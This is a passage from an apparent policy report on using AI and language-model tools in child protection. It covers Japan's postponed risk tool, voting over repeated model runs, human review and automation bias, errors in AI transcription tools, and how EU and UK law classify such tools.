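News reports presented this as an error rate. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes the tool as incorrect in about 60% of cases. That figure measures how often the tool failed to match the impressions of senior staff, who may have known how the cases turned out and might not have agreed with managers at another centre. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children. But ordinary disagreement between people would not explain why three times as many custody scores were too low as too high, and low scores are the more alarming kind in child protection.

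The form had no box for some dangers, such as a child's fear of a parent, or weight loss from severe neglect that fell short of the form's cut-off. Other boxes were too broad. A light scratch got the same tick as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor report from years ago got the same tick as a string of serious ones. The form could also make a case look worse than it was, because staff had nowhere to record that a grandmother could take the child in.

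Nomura Research Institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would be unlikely to make the tool accurate enough, because the form didn't record the information the tool needed. This seems right. If two children's forms have the same boxes ticked, the tool must give them the same score, which looks perfectly consistent even if one child has a scratch and the other has been beaten for months.

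The study set three conditions for using the tool nationwide: useful scores, no low scores for high-risk children, and a workload that staff could manage. The workload was mostly acceptable but the scores were not, and the study's expert committee decided to postpone the national launch.

Kishimoto and Kudo report that experts considered a longer form too slow to fill in, so adding more boxes would not have been an easy remedy. The agency in charge now plans to train a future version on free text, a less obvious choice when the design work began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Free text can describe how severe a bruise is, but a model's interpretation of it may change from run to run, so the agency would give up some repeatability to get more detail.

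An extract-then-rule tool can keep some of both if it includes questions about degree ("How many bruises, and where?") as well as presence, and if the model copies any worrying sentence that fits no question into a separate field for the supervisor. Suppose the nurse adds that the six-year-old boy flinched when a porter raised his arm. The rule doesn't cover flinching, so the supervisor needs to see that sentence along with the rest of the referral.

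Consistency with past practice also does not make a decision safe. Mie prefecture uses a different tool, which reports how often staff took children into custody in similar past cases. In 2022 it gave 39% for a girl who died the following year. Kishimoto and Kudo show that staff had decided to leave her at home the day before the tool produced that number, although news coverage suggested that they did so because of it. The number reflects earlier staff's decisions, so if they had been too slow to act on small bruises, the tool would consistently recommend the same delay.

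### What a vote can and cannot fix

Where a model's answer varies from run to run, a council can run the referral several times and take the most common answer. Let *p* be the chance that one run on a particular referral is right. If the runs are independent and there are two possible answers, the chance that a majority of five is right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct runs. At *p* = 0.8 they are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%. At *p* = 0.4 they add up to 32%.

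| One run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right | Two votes of 5 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 43% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 11% |

In both the top and bottom rows, two single runs would disagree 32% of the time, and voting lowers that to 11%. But the vote usually gives the right answer on one referral and the wrong answer on the other, and a tester who measured only the flip rate could not tell which was which. A similar problem occurred with the German crisis chats, where even a majority vote of 30 runs with the plainest prompt missed nearly everyone at very high risk.

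A supplier whose model is right 80% of the time can't assume that a majority vote of five runs will be right 94% of the time. The 94% figure holds only if the model has an 80% chance of being right on every referral. If it is always right on 80 referrals out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20, all five runs will make the same 20 mistakes and accuracy will stay at 80%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. In Ayyagari's reruns, most verdicts never changed, so a vote would not have changed them either.

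A simple majority vote also gives equal weight to missed harm and needless intervention. A council that fears missed harm more could escalate a referral if any one of five runs recommends it. If a single run detects a child in danger 40% of the time, this rule raises the chance of detection to 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). But a harmless referral that a single run would escalate 10% of the time would now be escalated 41% of the time, compared with under 1% by majority vote. The number of votes required is therefore a threshold, and the council should set it openly instead of accepting the software's default.

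### Sending split votes to a person

Disagreement between runs is also useful information. The software can act only on unanimous results and send every split to a supervisor, rather than accept a three-to-two majority.

Suppose a council gets 1,000 referrals and uses a model to assess them. 830 are clear, and each run of the model is right on these 98% of the time. Another 150 are borderline, and each run is right on these 60% of the time. On the remaining 20, the model makes the same mistake in every run, perhaps because it reads "on methadone" as current heroin use.

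| Kind of referral | Number | Split votes, sent to a supervisor | Unanimous but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 830 | 80 | 0 |
| Borderline | 150 | 137 | 1 or 2 |
| Same mistake every time | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The supervisor gets about 217 referrals, including nearly all the borderline ones, which is a good use of her time. But she sees none of the 20 on which the model is always wrong. These are almost all of the unreviewed errors, and running the model 50 times on each referral would not reveal them. To find them, the council would also have to give her a random sample of the unanimous answers.

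Supervisors are also most likely to disagree on the split cases, so these cases bring back the variation between people. If Astrid is on duty on Monday and Carl on Tuesday, identical referrals with identical split votes may still get different decisions. Two supervisors could judge each split case separately, but that would double the cost of the most expensive step.

### Test cases before every update

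All of these procedures can stop working when the supplier changes the model or the council edits its prompt. To check for this, the council can rerun a fixed set of test referrals before each update and count how many answers change. The set also needs referrals on which experienced practitioners have agreed an answer, so that the council can tell whether the changes are improvements. It should include pairs of referrals on either side of each threshold, and every kind of case the tool has got wrong before.

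A council should not approve an update on its overall score alone. Suppose the old version is right on 270 of 300 test referrals and the new one on 276. The new version may have corrected 18 answers and got 12 wrong that the old version got right. If three of those 12 concern babies with unexplained injuries, the council should reject the update despite the higher total. Japan's condition that no high-risk child may get a low score is a good pass mark for such cases, because a better average can't offset a failure.

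A test set can also give misleadingly high scores if a team uses it repeatedly to choose between prompts. Suppose 20 prompts are each right on 85% of referrals in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score around 91% on 100 test cases by luck. The team would choose that prompt, report 91% and get 85% in practice. To avoid this, someone outside the team should keep a second set of referrals and use it only for the final check. Both sets need new cases as the law and local practice change, but they should keep some old ones so that results remain comparable.

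The council can test before every update only if it knows that an update is coming. Where a supplier can change a model without notice, the council can run a small part of the test set every night and have the software raise an alarm if the answers change more than usual.

The council should also decide in advance what it will do if the tool fails a test. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that public bodies tend to keep weak projects going because stopping one looks like an admission of error, and they recommend setting the criteria for stopping before a project starts. To be able to switch off a screening tool, the council needs enough trained staff to screen referrals by hand the next morning.

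## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

A reviewer can correct a language model's mistake only if she can notice it. Suppose the social worker uses a transcription tool while visiting the invented family. The nine-year-old tells her that she takes the baby upstairs when her mother's partner starts throwing things. The tool's draft note covers the tidy kitchen and the boy's reading but leaves out that remark. The social worker may notice the omission because she heard the girl say it. Her manager, who has only the draft, will see a clear note and approve it.

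### What a reviewer needs

The manager's approval gives the children no extra protection, because she knows nothing beyond what the tool wrote. To catch this error she would need the recording, the social worker's own notes or a conversation with someone who was there.

She would also need time to use them. A manager who approves a dozen notes a day can't listen to an hour-long recording for each one. She would need relevant knowledge too, since a reviewer who has never heard of methadone treatment won't question a draft that calls someone receiving it a current heroin user. And she must be free to refuse a draft, with no more paperwork than approving it takes.

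### The pull of the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into two classes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a supervisor might close a nurse's referral because the tool rated it low, although its third line mentions a baby. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as a clinic's letter in the file.

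Research on automation bias, much of it on pilots and control rooms, links the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, both of which are normal at a council's duty desk. People rely on machines less blindly when they must answer to others for the result. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. For example, a supervisor who found a made-up drug treatment plan in the tool's output may later dismiss a correct warning from it.

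Even careful readers can drift towards the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The Danish social worker who raised a teenager's rating after seeing the tool's score may be an example, although the score may also have seemed like real information. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) cites research in which anchors affected the damages and criminal sentences that judges chose.

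A written draft can also anchor a reader to the topics it covers. If a draft accurately says that the kitchen was tidy but doesn't mention the baby, the social worker reading it will ask herself whether the kitchen was tidy and agree that it was, with nothing to prompt her to think about the baby.

### When the Allegheny scores were wrong

The best evidence on human review in real child protection work comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical tool rather than a language model, to help them decide which calls to investigate. It uses administrative records, such as earlier referrals and criminal history, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the referral.

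For a time, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores for some families. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have shown for 11,802 referrals and compared it with what workers did. They left out calls the county had to investigate by law, such as those about sexual abuse, so the results concern calls where workers had a choice.

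| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |
| Any score that required approval to close | 66% |
| Score that required approval but should not have | 57% |

If workers had just followed the scores, the first two rows would be the same. Instead, they investigated the underestimated families about twice as often, and they seem to have been right. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of these families for services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

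Workers were worse at overruling scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families whose referrals should not have needed approval to close. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that they discounted inflated scores. Being slow to overrule a false alarm is the safer error if the concern is missed harm, but it put those families through an investigation.

"Correct" in this study means the score the tool should have calculated, not the danger the child was really in, which nobody knew. The workers don't seem to have discovered the fault, since they saw only the score, not the figures behind it. They could still correct many of the fault's effects because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records directly, including the ones that had reached the tool as zeros. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues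 ask whether staff who started later would do as well, which their study can't show.

Ignoring the tool does not explain why the workers did well. Among referrals that qualified for the approval rule, the share investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards, while the share for all referrals stayed at about 45%.

Trail describes an official evaluation that found smaller benefits. It estimated that each month the tool led to 24 more children being correctly sent for investigation and 11 more being wrongly turned away. It found no improvement in the consistency of screening decisions, although the sample may have been too small to detect one.

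### The dispute over race

Researchers disagree about whether the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the tool was introduced, investigations of Black children fell slightly and those of white children rose slightly, but they concluded that it neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. Trail describes a later analysis that attributed a 2.5% reduction in racial differences in screening to the tool, with the largest effect for older children.

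He also describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that points the other way. If the workers had followed the tool automatically, they would have sent 37% more Black children for investigation than they did. The workers told the researchers that they deliberately closed more of the flagged referrals about Black children. They had little understanding of how the tool worked.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the 2.5% figure is for the tool used by people who could overrule it and the 37% figure is for the tool alone. Both could be true if the overrides kept the gap narrow. If so, pressure on workers to agree with the scores would widen it. Neither figure shows whether the overrides were good for the children. A worker who closes a referral may be correcting for years of unequal reporting or leaving a child in danger. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues suspected that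 the system was underprotecting white children.

According to Trail, analysts at the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, criticise the tool for counting criminal history however old it is, merging all the children in a family into one score, and using justice records that already reflect racial bias. A hotline worker can overrule the score for one family, but she can't correct these problems in the tool's design.

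### Lawyers and judges with a score in front of them

American family courts have not so far used risk scores. To study how the scores might affect decisions there, Trail, a former foster care lawyer, ran an online experiment with about 250 people who had experience of child welfare or juvenile law. Nearly all were lawyers, but 10 were judges and 13 were law students. They read about Jonas, aged 10, and Carlos, aged 5, in cases based on real neglect disputes in Texas. They then rated whether the state should take each boy into custody, answering as if they were the judge and using a six-point scale.

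Trail then showed each participant a low, medium or high risk score, chosen at random, and asked the same questions again. People who saw a high score moved towards removal compared with those who saw a low one, by 0.61 for Jonas and 0.79 for Carlos (apparently in points on the six-point scale). A medium score had about half the effect. Average confidence hardly changed (on taking Jonas into custody, it was 3.54 out of 5 before the score and 3.63 after).

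Changing an answer after seeing the score may be reasonable, since the vignette gave the model's accuracy as 90%. The real Allegheny tool scores between 70% and 80% on a different and more forgiving measure. Asking the same question again with the words "given the new predictive risk modeling score" also hints that the answer should change. And because Trail measured the effects against a low score, the gap may partly reflect low scores reassuring people rather than higher ones alarming them. The safest reading is that a score can change the decision in a close court case, and that the person deciding may not notice its influence.

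### Checking a draft instead of a score

A score adds one number to a file that the worker can still read. With a language model, workers may read a summary instead of the file, or the summary may itself become the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues described this risk in Allegheny before language models were common. They suggest that if the tool had also displayed a summary of the family's data, workers might have trusted the summary, looked less at the original records and missed more children whose scores were too low.

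The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2026 study of transcription tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, shows what checking a draft is like. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. The study relied on interviews, which can show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

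One draft recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed them before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names. One social worker described the language her tool used about children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. Omissions are harder to see, because every word in the note may be true. Bruff gave the example of a note that dwelt on the weather or someone's pets when it should have recorded that the parents' fierce arguments were distressing the child.

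Some people checked the draft line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Nobody Bruff's team interviewed thought that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues'. They can't all be right about their own records, and none of them would know about an error they had missed.

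Suppliers rely on practitioners to catch these errors. Beam, the company behind the widely used tool Magic Notes, advises practitioners to treat every output as a first draft that they review, edit and sign off. Newcastle City Council requires the same of its adult social care staff, who must correct the transcript before copying it into the case system. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that an evaluation commissioned by Beam found that practitioners saved time and felt their work with people had improved, but had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions, sometimes at length. If careful checking uses up much of the time saved, a council that requires it can't count on the full saving.

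Members of the public put a lot of weight on a social worker's check of a tool's output. Meers and colleagues gave English carers one of three versions of a story about a needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, a tool wrote a summary that she checked, and in the third, the story didn't mention a check. Carers rated the third version much lower on almost every measure of fairness. They rated the checked summary better than handwritten notes on transparency, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. They knew that the social worker had checked the summary, but not how long she had spent on it.

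Managers can make errors harder to catch. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that first-line managers there check that notes are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. Making notes individual is a good aim, but in Victoria, a lawyer caught the ChatGPT report largely because of its odd style. A manager who fixes the style without checking the notes against the recording removes a clue that could help someone find the errors still in them.

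### A summary on top of the file

The Disclosure and Barring Service, the British body that decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, uses an AI tool to summarise the evidence in each referral. Illingworth (2026) found the service's official record of the tool and describes it in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The summary cites a source for each point and is already attached when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month. They still make every decision and must review the source documents.

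That is 75 cases each, or about two hours per case if they did nothing else. Two hours is enough to read a short file properly, though perhaps not a long one with photographs and police statements. So the caseworkers may well have the time and the information, but they may not use them, because they see the summary before the evidence.

The service lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and proposes training, guidance, compulsory reading of the sources and management checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. His stronger point is that automatic checks can miss omissions, because they compare the summary only with the extracts that the search step retrieved. If that step misses a page describing a teaching assistant's earlier conduct, the summary can match the extracts perfectly, every citation can lead to a real document, and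 the case can still stop at the first stage because there appears to be no reason to continue.

### What happens to 1,000 drafts

Suppose a council's tools produce 1,000 draft notes in a month, 50 of them contain a serious error, and social workers catch 70% of those 50. They catch 35, and the other 15 go into children's files. A council that hasn't measured its own catch rate doesn't know whether it is 90% or 30%.

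One remedy is to have a manager read every note as well. How much this helps depends on why the social workers missed those 15 errors.

| The manager's check | Errors she catches out of 15 | Errors left in the files |
|---|---|---|
| She catches 70% of whatever the social workers missed | 10 or 11 | 4 or 5 |
| She reads only the draft, and 10 of the 15 errors are omissions | 3 or 4 | 11 or 12 |
| She reads only the draft, and all 15 errors are omissions | 0 | 15 |

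The errors that survive a first reading are the hard ones, and the manager can't detect an omission by reading the note alone. She will therefore tend to miss the same errors as the social workers, whereas the top row would require her misses to be independent of theirs. People tend to imagine the top row when they add a second reviewer. In the bottom row, even a third and fourth reader would catch nothing more. At two minutes a note, the manager would spend 33 hours a month reading and catch nothing, and social workers who know that she reads after them may take less care. She would do more good by listening to the recordings of 30 visits.

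A better model doesn't guarantee fewer errors in the files either. Suppose an update reduces the serious errors from 50 to 20. Social workers go weeks without seeing one, begin to skim, and catch only 20%. Sixteen errors then reach the files, one more than before the update. The 20% figure is deliberately pessimistic, but people do follow a system more readily when they have seen it work well.

The council would find it hard to tell from its own figures that this had happened, because a fall in corrections from 35 to 4 would look like success. Abridge, an American company whose tool writes doctors' notes, monitors clinicians' edits as one sign of quality, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). But clinicians may make few edits because the notes are accurate or because they haven't read them. An absence of complaints is no more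 informative, since doctors don't report errors they miss. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* describes a case in Ontario, where the Auditor General found that approved tools had generated false and incomplete medical notes. Officials replied that they had no reports of harm and that doctors must review each note.

### Better ways to arrange the check

Having the reviewer judge the case before she sees the output can limit anchoring. Allegheny does this, according to Trail, by hiding the score until the worker has made an initial decision. This may partly explain why workers there resisted wrong scores so well, and caseworkers who open a file with the summary on top may not do as well. A supervisor can read the nurse's referral and record "section 17 assessment" before looking at the model's recommendation. After a visit, the social worker can take a minute to write down the most important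 things the children said before she opens the draft. If "takes the baby upstairs" is on her list but not in the draft, she will notice that it is missing.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the model's output can still be influenced by it. The lawyers in Trail all answered before they saw a score, and they still changed their answers afterwards. Answering first also reduces the savings councils most hope for, because a supervisor who must read the whole referral first gains little from a summary of it.

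A second design is blind double review, in which another reviewer checks the original drafts without seeing the first reviewer's corrections. It can give an estimate of how many errors both people missed. If the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*

Suppose the first reviewer finds 35 errors and the second finds 30, including 21 of the first reviewer's 35, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, there are 50 in total. Together they have found 44, so both missed about 6. On a sample of 200 drafts, the numbers would be a fifth as large and the estimate would be very rough.

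The formula works only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both work from the draft alone and find the same 35 visible errors, the estimated total is 35 × 35 / 35 = 35, and the council will conclude that nobody missed anything, even though both reviewers missed the 15 omissions. The second reviewer therefore needs a different source, preferably the recording.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester knows where the errors are. Suppose a council mixes 40 altered drafts in with its ordinary ones and reviewers catch 28. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. A breakdown by type of error may be more useful. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 invented statements but only 10 of 20 omissions, the council would know to train them to spot omissions.

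Planted errors have to be realistic, because obvious ones don't test how carefully staff review. Staff should know that the council plants errors, but not when, or the first person to miss one will reasonably feel tricked. Knowing about the tests may make staff more careful than usual, which is good for the children but means the results will overstate how many errors staff normally catch. Software must block altered notes from entering the real file, and no one should plant an error in a live referral where a delay could hurt a child.

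Compulsory review of borderline cases works like sending split votes to a supervisor, and it too needs to be paired with review of a random sample of apparently clear cases. Some American agencies have done roughly the reverse. Trail cites research that found many states' policies favour the risk score over the worker's judgement when the two disagree in a borderline case.

For screening decisions, it seems best to start by having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the model's output, because this keeps an independent view of every case. For notes of visits, a council would learn more from deliberately removing details from some notes to see whether reviewers notice, and from checking a sample of notes against the recordings, than from requiring another signature.

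The people described in the notes can also check them, and they know things that managers don't. Patients in British health care have found serious errors in AI-written records, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*. One record stated that a patient had demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, when the scan had shown none. A mother could point out that she never agreed to drug treatment. But families also have reasons to dispute true statements, and a social worker must not show the nine-year-old's words to a man who throws glasses.

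When a council and a parent disagree about what was said, the recording can settle it, but some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. Many care cases will still be in progress long after that. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that if a council relies on a note of suicidal thoughts and the parent denies having voiced any, the court has nothing to check the note against once the audio is gone. She adds that a parent could also deny an accurate note, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise.

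### Who answers for a missed error

At present, the social worker is mostly responsible for errors in AI-written notes. She signs the note, her professional code makes her responsible for accurate records, and both the supplier and the council tell her to check it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that she could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate AI-written notes, according to *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW). Bruff asked whether responsibility should instead extend across the system, as far as the companies that build the underlying models, and said this was unclear. The law on human oversight partly settles who is responsible.

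There are good reasons to keep some of the responsibility with the person who signs. She was at the visit, and accountability is one of the few things known to reduce automation bias. If no particular person had been accountable for the note about suicidal thoughts, it might well have gone into the file.

But she can fairly be held responsible only for errors she had the means to catch. If the tool invented a sentence about a conversation she attended and she signed without reading it, that is her failure. If a summary of a 400-page history left out a police report and she had an hour to decide, most of the fault lies with whoever set that time limit. If a council bought the tool without testing it for omissions, or a supplier knew it filled silences with plausible text and didn't warn anyone, reviewers can't fix that error by correcting individual notes. Blaming her for those errors would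 also leave their cause uncorrected, putting other families at risk.

Morgan said that he introduced Magic Notes to give his staff more time with families, not to cut costs, but that some other areas had seen the hours saved as a chance to give social workers more cases. A manager who does that takes away time social workers need to check the tool's output, and should share the blame when an error gets through.

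## Which legal duties apply?

The checks, logs and explanations that the law requires depend largely on how it classifies a tool. European Union law sets detailed duties for tools it classes as high-risk, and most of these duties don't apply to other tools. British law focuses on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The United States has federal rules for child welfare databases but no general statute on AI.

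### Is a child protection tool high-risk in Europe?

Suppose the nurse's family lived in an EU country with procedures like England's. Under the EU AI Act, a tool like the council's is high-risk if its intended purpose matches an entry in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so a use that only resembles an entry doesn't count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples, but none of those for public services is a child protection tool. A tool's class depends on what it is for, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change it.

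The closest entry is point 5(a), which covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Commission counts social assistance, housing support and childcare among these services, and describes them as things people apply for or receive. A nursery place for the baby fits that description, but an investigation fits it poorly because the mother never applied for one and may not want it.

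If a screening tool recommends closing a nurse's referral, it spares the parents an enquiry but may also deny the children an assessment for help. The possible loss of help is a good argument for classing the tool as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission treats a tool that ranks people for scarce home care as high-risk because it influences who gets the care.

A supplier could reply that its tool only finds children who may be in danger. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside the entry, which supports this argument. But the example applies only if the output doesn't influence who gets the service or who comes first, and a screening tool's output usually does. A tool that rates referrals therefore seems more likely than not to be high-risk, though the supplier would have a respectable case. The guidelines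 are still a draft and will not be binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Point 5(a) is easy to overlook. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* describes a European project on a tool to flag possible child abuse in hospital records. Workshop participants asked whether the tool was a form of banned "social scoring", which means judging people by their behaviour or traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion. They reasonably concluded that it wasn't. They also thought it didn't directly affect people in the Act's high-risk areas, and gave education, employment, law enforcement, housing and migration as examples. They didn't name social services, although they accepted that a flag could get social services involved with a family. When the project tried GPT-3.5 on more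 than 21,000 admissions, about 5% were false positives. If that rate applies to all the admissions, the model wrongly flagged roughly 1,000 children.

### Police, courts and crisis chats

Point 6(a) covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when they are used by or for law enforcement authorities. The European Commission calls domestic violence risk tools, which may draw on social services records, a classic example. Whether an authority counts as law enforcement depends on the task it is performing, whatever its name. A council looking into a child's welfare would normally be doing administrative work, so point 6(a) would not normally cover its tools, even though child abuse is a crime.

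The same model could therefore fall into different classes depending on who uses it and for whom. If the police used it to rate how much danger the mother was in from the nurse's report, that use would be high-risk. If the council ran the same report through the model, point 6(a) would apply only if the police had asked the council to do it for them.

Point 8(a) covers tools that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. According to the European Commission, social services may be acting for the court when the court appoints them to write a report. A model that weighed the evidence for such a report could then be high-risk. In an English-style care case, however, the council applies for the order and is a party to the case, so a tool that drafted its evidence would fall outside this entry.

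Point 5(d), on emergency calls and triage, is the relevant entry for crisis services. The European Commission classes as high-risk a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. The nine-year-old, though, would be more likely to type her message into a general-purpose chatbot. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which reviews the list, concludes that most self-help chatbots match no entry and promises to monitor them.

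Several people and organisations consulted for that review also complained of gaps in point 5(a), but their examples were welfare benefits and social housing. The Commission can add a use to the list without a new act of parliament if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. An entry for child protection screening would end the argument over point 5(a).

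### Why a drafting tool may be exempt

Article 6(3) lets a supplier exempt a tool that matches an entry but has only a minor role. The tool must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot departures from past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The supplier decides for itself whether the tool qualifies, but a tool that profiles people can't be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's health, reliability, behaviour or similar characteristics, which is more or less what a risk rating does.

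The European Commission exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and someone applying for help, if the case handler is present and can check the summary. The social worker who visits the invented family meets that condition, but her supervisor, the conference and the judge do not. The Commission exempts the tool because the summary supports the case handler's decision without determining it. That reason is much weaker when the person deciding has little information besides the summary.

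A small extra feature can also end an exemption. The European Commission doesn't accept that sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" is a narrow procedural task, or that making a recommendation on a particular case is a preparatory task. If parts work together, it treats them as one system, so a supplier that added a "suggested risk level" to its transcription app couldn't exempt the app by arguing that transcription is harmless.

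The table applies the draft guidelines to the invented family.

| What the tool does | Likely class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note of the home visit | Exempt | The social worker was there and can check it |
| Drafts the note and suggests a risk level | Probably high-risk | The rating profiles the parents |
| Rates the nurse's referral for the council | Probably high-risk, but open to dispute | It affects who gets help, but child protection isn't listed |
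| Ranks families for scarce support services | High-risk | It influences access to a public service |
| Rates the mother's danger for the police | High-risk | It assesses a possible victim of crime |
| Drafts the council's own evidence for court | Outside the court entry | The council is a party to the case |

### What high-risk status would require

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for Annex III tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

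From then on, Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk tool to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the agency using the tool to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for child protection, where a care case or complaint can easily last longer.

The Act gives little detail about what most logs must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, logs must record the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked it. The Act has no such list for a tool that rates referrals. A supplier might therefore meet the logging rule without storing the full prompt, the discarded runs or the supervisor's edits.

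Article 14 requires suppliers to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Act doesn't mention time for review, although "support" could reasonably include it. A manager who has two minutes per note is unlikely to find the problems that would justify rejecting a draft, even with the authority to reject it.

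Before first using a high-risk tool in most of the listed areas, a public body must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires it to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who might be harmed, who will oversee the tool, and what it will do if something goes wrong. Results from running the same case repeatedly, or with the names changed, would be natural evidence for this assessment, but the article doesn't require them.

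Article 86 would help the mother directly. If a decision based on a high-risk tool's output significantly affects her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the agency to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She could at least learn that a rating existed. But if the agency pasted the model's rationale into its reply, it might give her reasons that had little influence on the rating. And if the agency closed the referral, the children would be unlikely to know there was a decision to ask about.

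### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed British law on automated decisions, which had banned them with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions more freely if they provide safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. People affected by a decision must get information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

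The rules apply to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone and are made without meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, significant effects include effects on access to essential public services, and a decision can matter more to a child than to other people. Closing the nurse's referral would very likely qualify.

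The supervisor's involvement is meaningful only if she reviews each decision while she can still change it, and has the discretion and authority to do so. She must also consider the relevant information each time, and have enough training to understand the tool's logic and limitations. The council should record how she was involved in each decision. If she clicks "approve" without opening the referral, the decision is still automated.

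This test affects the earlier example in which a council ran 1,000 referrals through a model several times and sent the 217 with split votes to a supervisor. If software acted on the other 783, those would be automated decisions. Checking a random sample of them wouldn't change that, because the ICO states that spot checks are not enough. The council would have to apply the legal safeguards to all 783.

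The council may also need a specific legal basis for the decision. The nurse's report mentions signs of heroin use, which is probably health data, and the law restricts automated decisions based on such sensitive information. The council would need the person's explicit consent, a contract, or a law that requires or authorises the decision, and the last two also need a recognised public interest. Parents under investigation can hardly consent freely and have no contract with the council, so it would have to rely on a law. The Children Act gives councils a duty to make enquiries, but it isn't obvious that this authorises software to decide against making them.

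The ICO doesn't treat it as a separate decision when software applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. In an extract-then-rule design, a council's threshold probably wouldn't count as such a rule unless someone checked the model's answers. The threshold depends on those answers, such as whether a carer "currently uses drugs", and producing them involves analysing personal information.

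A transcription tool is easier to classify. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) puts AI meeting summaries outside the rules on automated decision-making in most cases, because a summary is unlikely to have a significant effect by itself. "Most cases" presumably means ordinary office meetings. A false note of suicidal thoughts could seriously affect a family, but as long as a social worker and a supervisor properly consider the case, the decision is still theirs. Other data protection duties, including accuracy, still apply to the note.

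These details could change. The guidance is out for consultation, and the law firm Edwin Coe expects a final version later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow. *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for further legislation that defines meaningful involvement. A clearer definition would help, since the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

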